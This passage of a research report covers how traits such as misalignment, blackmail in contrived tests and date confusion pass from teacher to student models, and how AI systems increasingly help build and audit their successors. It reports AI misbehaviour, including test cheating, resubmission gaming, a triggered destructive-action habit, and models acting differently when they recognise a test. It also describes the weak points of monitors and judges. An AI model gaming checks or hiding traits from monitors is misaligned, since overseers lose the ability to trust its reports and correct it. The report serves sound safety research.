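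Misalignment can spread in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another test, a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers trained a student only on the reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

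The evidence suggests that the traits did not pass through hints the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues searched the data by hand and with language models and could not reliably detect the traits. Stronger evidence came from changing the student. When the teacher was built on GPT-4.1 nano, a student built on the same model learned the teacher's preference from its numbers, but one built on Qwen2.5 did not. Qwen2.5 should have learned it too if the numbers had contained a generally meaningful hint. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

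### Why imitation can carry an unrelated trait

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough step of imitation moves a student towards its teacher on any training data, provided that both started from the same weights. For squared error, the idea fits in one line. Suppose that training for the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ gives the effect of each weight on the output. A small step to reduce this difference moves the student by

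$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The product $\Delta^{\top}\delta$ is never negative for any $x$, so the student cannot move against the teacher's direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and its answer to a number question is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second. Training on owls raises the teacher's first weight to 0.1, which changes its number answer to 0.06. A student that also starts at zero and takes one gradient step to match that answer ends up with weights of 0.036 and 0.048. Its liking for owls is now 36% of the teacher's, even though it was trained only on the number question.

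A student that starts with weights of 0 and 0.2 outputs 0.16 for the number question. Training it to match the teacher's output of 0.06 lowers its first weight from 0 to −0.06, which weakens its preference for owls. When the student and teacher start with different weights, imitation can strengthen or weaken the trait.

The theorem covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for imitation and digit recognition were almost perpendicular, but pointed slightly the same way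 on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

In language models, much of the effect comes from a single direction in the model's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average change that an instruction to love an animal makes to those activations. Adding this change, called a *steering vector*, to a model's activations can alter its behaviour. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

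The vector affects what a model writes about animals and slightly shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student built on the same model can imitate the numbers better by learning the vector, and so it also acquires the preference for the animal. This also explains why some traits fail to transfer. In Qwen2.5, directly adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not produce the preference, and students did not learn it either.

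Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they updated the whole model. A developer who trains all the weights may therefore not face this risk.

### Tracing a trait by swapping answers

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that two Gemini models scored much the same on safety tests after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as they did at the end of training. So the example answers used for fine-tuning are a natural place to look for the source of an unwanted trait.

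In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three *hereditary traits*, which Gemini had after fine-tuning and some other models lacked:

- *Date confusion:* when summarising documents dated 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026.
- *Blackmail:* in a highly contrived test, the model uses compromising information as leverage.
- *Negative emotion:* the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

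The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them with four different sets of answers. One set was the original answers from Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Flash showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. Its scores also tended to follow those of Kimi and GLM when they were its teachers. Only the answers differed between these runs, so neither the prompts nor Flash's pretraining can explain the difference. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

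The team then changed the answers only on selected prompts. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
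| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Still absent |

Gemini's answers about dates were enough to cause date confusion in the student but were not necessary, since the confusion persisted after their deletion. Without those prompts, the student had no examples of how to treat dates and behaved much as its teacher would have. Olmo's answers removed the confusion by giving the student examples of different behavior.

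Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, also raised the blackmail rate. Gemini or Olmo had refused these prompts, so a search for examples of blackmail would probably not have flagged them.

### Which explanations remain

Google DeepMind rejects subliminal learning as the cause because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights. That is a good reason to rule out the mechanism in Cloud and colleagues' theorem, but not faint patterns that any model could learn from ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites a case where such a transfer still occurred after the whole dataset was paraphrased.

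Two main explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail. Many answers may contain a form of the trait too mild for filters to catch, and the student may generalise from it. Alternatively, the student may infer what kind of assistant would have written all the answers and adopt the rest of that assistant's character. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student that learns to role-play will also blackmail.

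A variant of the second explanation is that the student learns that it is Gemini and draws on descriptions of Gemini in its pretraining data. This alone is unlikely to explain all three traits, because they responded differently to the same changes.

Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but the choice of teacher made little difference. The researchers are unsure whether Gemini's prompts fail to show how a model should react to repeated criticism or some of the answers to them encourage frustration. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Olmo's pretrained model scored lower than Flash after training on the same data.

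A follow-up with open models used teachers and students from different families. With a Gemma teacher that blackmailed in nearly every trial, a Nemotron student's blackmail rate rose from 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts, about 4% of the data, left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's answers cut it to 9%. These findings agree closely with the Gemini result, although a pretrained Qwen student did not pick up the blackmail.

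The follow-up found a different result for negative emotion, which passed from Gemma to Qwen even after a filter removed every answer rated as showing any. Removing all answers that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not reduce its negative emotion. This is further evidence that students don't merely act out what they have read about their teacher.

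### When filtering works

Filtering can remove a trait if the harmful examples form a distinct group. Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a control experiment that mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model then chose 6,000 examples to remove, including 97% of the risky ones, and the misalignment rate fell to zero. Removing 6,000 at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%.

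The same methods did no better than removing documents at random for most of the general habits that a model acquired from a sample of Olmo's fine-tuning data. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible for this phrase did not make the model use it less. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests, which became less frequent after filtering.

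Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that many of them were present before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant training would bring them out. This explanation fits the general habits better than date confusion, which depended on the source of the answers.

More thorough filtering has not solved the problem in other settings. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied students of an agent that preferred destructive actions. An extra check by a language model removed one of 1,200 filtered records, and the average transfer rate was 41.8% with the check and 35.5% without it. Individual runs varied too much to show that the check increased transfer. *A balloon effect* (2026) held constant the number values that carried a teacher's preference, but students still differed according to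 their teacher. The remaining effect was reversed, and students of the raven teacher became more likely to name snails.

A developer can also intervene in the training itself, though a targeted control is less useful against a trait that nobody has noticed. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026), one such control cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

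### Passing on a good trait

The same persistence could help developers. Google DeepMind suggests that once a teacher has learned a desired behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models should be easier. A developer might then do the difficult training once and let later generations inherit the result.

The agent study provides some evidence for this. Students of a teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the baseline. The filter had removed only destructive actions, so this may have been ordinary imitation, but that would be enough for a developer who wants a cautious model.

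The open-model follow-up also tested honesty on politically sensitive Chinese topics. A Llama student of a Qwen model denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, even after its training data was filtered for bad answers. Adding 660 questions on such topics, with honest answers from another model, to the 20,000 training prompts reduced this to about 5%, a far greater improvement than filtering produced.

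One teacher in the agent study took destructive actions mainly when a trigger phrase was present, but its students inherited none of this habit. Although the habit may have been too weak to pass on, the result leaves open whether a desirable trait that applies only in certain circumstances would transfer. Iterated distillation and amplification relies on imitation to pass on aims along with skill. Imitation can clearly pass on more than its examples show, but that can include flaws such as date confusion as well as desirable traits such as caution.

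### Traits over several generations

These experiments all stop after one step from teacher to student. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still recommended research into whether traits persist over several steps. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations in three lineages. They fine-tuned each first teacher on 90 examples about owls. Every later generation was a fresh copy of the original Qwen2.5 model, trained only on its predecessor's filtered numbers.

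The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first step was the only one that switched from text about owls to numbers. After it, each generation kept about 90% of its predecessor's rate on average. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth generation would have been at 0.3%.

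Training on owls had shifted the teachers' activations in a particular direction, and Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had moved in that direction. The tenth generation still showed 58% of the teachers' shift. Without the default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, these students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the internal shift remained. Adding a student's shift to the original model made that model mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test in a setting that differs from training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

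These lineages were favourable cases, because the researchers chose two of the three first teachers for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, which left little training data, and the trait died out. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears or levels off.

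Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, without filtering them out of the training text. When every generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In experiments where the models generated documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth could also depend on small changes in the setup. In one case, a superstitious optimism grew when it was first instilled with 24 examples but nearly disappeared with 26. Where this trait grew, the model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

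Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and training favoured the predecessor's answers over the original model's. Such training rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, so it strengthens the trait every round. The penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent this, because the reference was always the previous generation. Restarting each generation from the original model stopped the growth in nearly every setting.

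The preference training in this experiment assumes users always prefer the newer model's answers, which makes growth more likely than mixed feedback would. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Roe and colleagues tested a lineage like the one in the Gemini study, where teacher and student start from different weights. How long date confusion would last in such a lineage is still unknown.

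## AI systems that help train their successors

In the distillation experiments, one generation of models influenced the next only through the text it wrote, and people designed everything else. At the companies that build the largest models, models now also write much of the software, run experiments and grade results, so a fault in one generation could reach the next through a bug, a badly chosen experiment or a lenient grade.

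### What models do and what people decide

The most detailed public account is *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to this account, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Another Claude model reviews each proposed change before it is added. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Engineers now add code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

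Claude also runs experiments towards goals that people set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

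People still decide most of what is worth studying, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had made a poor decision. A second Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a poor decision, but these results do not show that its judgement is better than a researcher's. The judge also came from the same model family as the models it judged.

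In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, two skills that a model would need to supervise its successors. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

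The human share of the work is shrinking. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these figures.

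Faster progress also leaves people less time to check each piece of work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. If the work to check also grows tenfold and people spend the same hours checking it, each piece gets a tenth of the attention.

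### Automated alignment researchers

Developers could respond by having models do more of the safety work too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour for which public benchmarks already existed. For each one, they ran the following procedure:

1. Four agents review the literature and write a shared survey.
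2. Five automated researchers, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trains a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five researchers can see it.

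Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to 48 hours. The score combines three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $b_i$ on benchmark $i$ and the trained model scores $s_i$, out of a maximum of 1, then

$$\text{gap closed} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i - b_i}{1 - b_i}\right)^{1/k}$$

This is a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 32%, while its ordinary average would be 55%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

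| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
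| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers then checked whether the methods had merely fitted the benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an audit where one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. When the automated researchers optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered.

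Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check on general ability, so the automated researchers had little to beat. The study is good evidence that models can search cheaply through many methods when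 a benchmark can score them, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people. However, starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not change their results, which suggests that they did not need one for this kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Two-thirds of these cases involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. But an Opus 4.8 model made the final decision on which attempts by other Opus 4.8 models counted as cheating.

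A smaller trial came closer to training a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that ranks slightly above Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. With the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

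### When each generation assesses the next

Anthropic describes one way that such a process could go wrong: the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a lineage could fail even if no model is trying to undermine the work. They assume that the first agent is not *scheming*, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. Their argument has five premises:

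1. Agent N and human researchers produce the evidence on whether Agent N+1 is safe. If developers accept it, Agent N+1 helps to assess Agent N+2.
2. Some of this work is hard to check, because it has no clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.
3. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
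4. Errors in different pieces of evidence are correlated, because the agents share weights and training data and the reviewers share biases.
5. Developers cannot safely correct these errors by trial and error, since releasing a misaligned agent could be catastrophic.

If the premises hold, developers could collect a lot of favourable evidence about a dangerous model. Deciding what a test result implies about behaviour after release is a key example of work that is hard to check. An honesty benchmark measures honesty only on the benchmark, so someone still has to judge whether the model will be honest when it has real power, and no one can safely find out by giving it that power.

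The fourth premise has the largest numerical effect. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that they are all wrong is then at least 5%, nearly half a million times higher. Reading any one paper more carefully would reveal the problem only if the reader questioned the theory.

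One objection is that human science has the same weaknesses and still makes progress. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such correction depends on being able to test an idea and survive a bad result. They also expect automated research to be worse than human research in several ways, partly because there will be more of it and it may contain unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

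That comparison with human research is the least certain part of the argument. The paper cites evidence that current models cheat or misreport their work on very hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding problems. But people caught these errors. Automated research also has advantages that get little weight in the argument. A developer can rerun an agent hundreds of times with different instructions and see how often its conclusion changes, which nobody can do with a human scientist.

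The results on the ten failures do little to weaken the argument. They support the first premise by showing that one Claude model can help to align a slightly stronger one. They do not test the second, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could measure, citing Bowkis and colleagues' concern as a reason. The automated researchers would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody had thought to measure. The third premise is also largely untested, since methods were selected by benchmark score rather than human approval.

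The study does provide some evidence for the fourth. Although five agents worked on each failure, they tended to converge on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. The five agents read the same survey, saw one another's results and shared the same weights, so their work amounts to much less than five independent attempts. In two extra runs that accepted only methods a model rated as novel, the audit results were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

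The fifth premise remains untested, because mistakes on these small research models had no serious consequences. That safety also makes such experiments useful for testing the second and third premises. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research projects that were finished after their training data ends, so that the right answers are known but the agents have not seen them. Researchers could then measure how often people accept a persuasive wrong conclusion.

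### The arithmetic of ten handovers

A simple calculation makes long lineages look fragile. Suppose each handover from one generation to the next preserves the original objective with probability 0.95. If the handovers are independent, the chance that all ten preserve it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

After 50 handovers the chance is 8%. The 0.95 is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure, and objectives can also shift gradually. Even with the right figure, the formula could greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance.

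For the same average risk per handover, blind spots shared between generations make it more likely that all ten handovers succeed, because they concentrate the failures in fewer lineages. Suppose the whole 5% risk comes from a single flaw in the developer's method, which either ruins every handover or never matters. The chance that all ten succeed is then 95%. If half of the risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent, the chance is about 75%.

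Shared blind spots between reviewers raise the risk that a model passes a damaged objective to its successor. Suppose 20% of handovers would damage the objective, and two reviewers each catch half of these cases, which the developer then fixes. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a quarter of the damaging cases get past both, so the risk per handover is 5%. If they always miss the same cases, half get through and the risk is 10%. The chance that ten handovers all preserve the objective then falls from about 60% to 35%. Two copies of the same model could easily miss the same cases.

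Outside checks break the formula in another way, because they can restore an objective after a bad handover. Let $x_n$ be the chance that generation $n$ serves the original objective, and let $c$ be the chance that an outside check finds and repairs earlier damage at the next handover:

$$x_{n+1} = 0.95\,x_n + c\,(1-x_n)$$

| Chance of repair, $c$ | After 10 handovers | After 50 handovers | Long-run level |
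|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 10% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With any chance $c$ of repair, the probability levels off at $c/(c+0.05)$ instead of falling to zero. A small share of true answers has a similar effect on a biased judge. The check has to come from outside the lineage, because a damaged generation may be worse at recognising its own damage, which would lower $c$ when repair is most needed.

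Repair also helps only with failures that the check can detect. If 5% of handovers go wrong, and one in five of those causes damage that no outside test would find, then 1% of all handovers cause undetectable damage. After 50 handovers, about 40% of lineages would have such damage, however well other failures were repaired.

### How far the game results carry over

Game-playing programs have four safeguards that developers might hope to copy when training successors.

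| Safeguard | In games | In successor training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rules decide every result in the same way | Verifiers do this for code and proofs, but judges score most other behaviour |
| Stored ancestors | Past players return as opponents and expose forgotten skills | Old checkpoints can take the same tests, but there is no match to play |
| Dedicated exploiters | Some agents train only to beat the current player | Auditing models look for bad behaviour, and a judge decides whether they found it |
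| Outside tests | People and separately trained programs play the finished agent | Outside evaluators test the model with whatever access the developer allows |

Fixed rules transfer best to the parts of AI research that a program can check. If Claude makes training code run faster, a timer and correctness tests can confirm it in every generation, but they cannot confirm that the resulting model has good values. A successor may therefore improve reliably at the checkable work while its other behaviour changes.

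A developer could use stored ancestors differently from a league's old players, by having them review their descendants' work. An early checkpoint cannot have inherited a fault that entered the lineage later. But an ancestor may already have the fault, and a frozen reviewer can fall behind the models it grades. Keeping ancestors also lets a developer return to an earlier model if someone notices the problem in time.

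Dedicated exploiters depend most heavily on an agreed score. For AlphaStar's exploiters, a win was evidence of a weakness. The rules of Go awarded the game to the attacker that captured KataGo's stones, however highly KataGo had rated its own position. In Chen and colleagues' Petri audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both looked for bad behaviour and judged whether it had occurred. An audit like this can provoke a serious failure and still give the audited model a good mark if the judge applies the same standard of acceptable behaviour as that model.

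The Go experiments also showed that a program that beats every earlier attacker can still lose to the next one. This problem is probably harder for a lineage of language models, because users can approach a language model in far more ways than an opponent can play Go. Outside tests therefore matter at least as much for language models, but their developers can control those tests more than any Go program's developer could. Anyone could train an attacker against KataGo on their own computers, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to see internal data, and Anthropic could redact METR's report. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

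The comparison fails most clearly when a line of models helps write its own tests, since no generation of AlphaZero could redefine checkmate. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents to eventually propose the measures of alignment that later research optimises, so a flaw in one measure would affect everything built on it. AI-designed evaluations failed to impress METR's staff, which suggests that models were not yet ready for this job in November 2026. The danger may be greater once their evaluations are good enough for people to adopt but still contain flaws that people miss.

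In other respects, a lineage of language models has advantages over one of game players. Its models start from human text instead of random weights, and a developer can read their reasoning and change the training data. The developer can also train each generation from a fresh starting point instead of its predecessor's weights. In the distillation experiments, this usually stopped a trait from growing.

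### Measuring change between releases

A drift monitor compares models from different generations on the same tests and raises an alarm if their scores differ too much. Whether it works depends largely on which earlier model it uses for comparison and how small a change it can detect.

Chen and colleagues' check on general ability illustrates both. A method fails the check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's. On a test of 200 prompts with detailed instructions, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although the score fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't prove that ability is unchanged.

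A loss of ten points may be acceptable in a single round of training. But a developer who compared each generation only with its parent could accept that loss every time, and a score of 80% could fall to 30% in five handovers without failing the check. Comparing every generation with the first would reveal the decline at the second handover, when the total loss reached 20 points.

Detecting smaller changes takes much more data. For a model that scores around 70%, detecting a drop of 2 points under the same rule would take about 8,000 prompts, 40 times as many as Chen and colleagues used. A developer could use fewer prompts by comparing the two models' answers to each one, because some prompts are harder than others for both models.

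Many monitors would also have to combine several measures into one number, which can hide the change that matters. If nine traits each improve by 2 points and honesty falls by 20, the average falls by only 0.2 points. Separate limits for each trait avoid this but produce more false alarms. With 20 independent traits and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an unchanged model would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

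A test may also stop measuring what it was designed to measure. Tasks become too easy for newer models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made a model more aware of being tested. Measuring internal activity can supplement behavioural tests. The lineage that inherited a liking for owls, for example, kept much of the internal shift even in settings where it stopped mentioning owls. But researchers first have to know which internal direction to measure.

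Even a perfect monitor would detect only that two models differ, not why. *The Moving Target* found that trust scores vary considerably between ordinary releases, and successive releases also differ in size, pretraining data, training methods and the behaviour their developers want. A less cautious successor may have inherited a fault from the model that wrote its training data, or its developers may have decided that the old model refused too often. Change between releases therefore does not prove inherited drift, and scores can stay stable despite an inherited fault if new safety training masks it.

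A developer could isolate what a model inherits from its predecessor by training two copies of the same checkpoint in the same way, one with the predecessor's data and grading and the other with another source's. Google DeepMind's answer-swapping experiments did this for training examples and traced date confusion to the teacher. The same design could work for automated alignment research. Sonnet 5 needed only about 60 hours to produce its data for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, so a developer could repeat the exercise with models from several unrelated families and check whether each has a distinct effect on the result.
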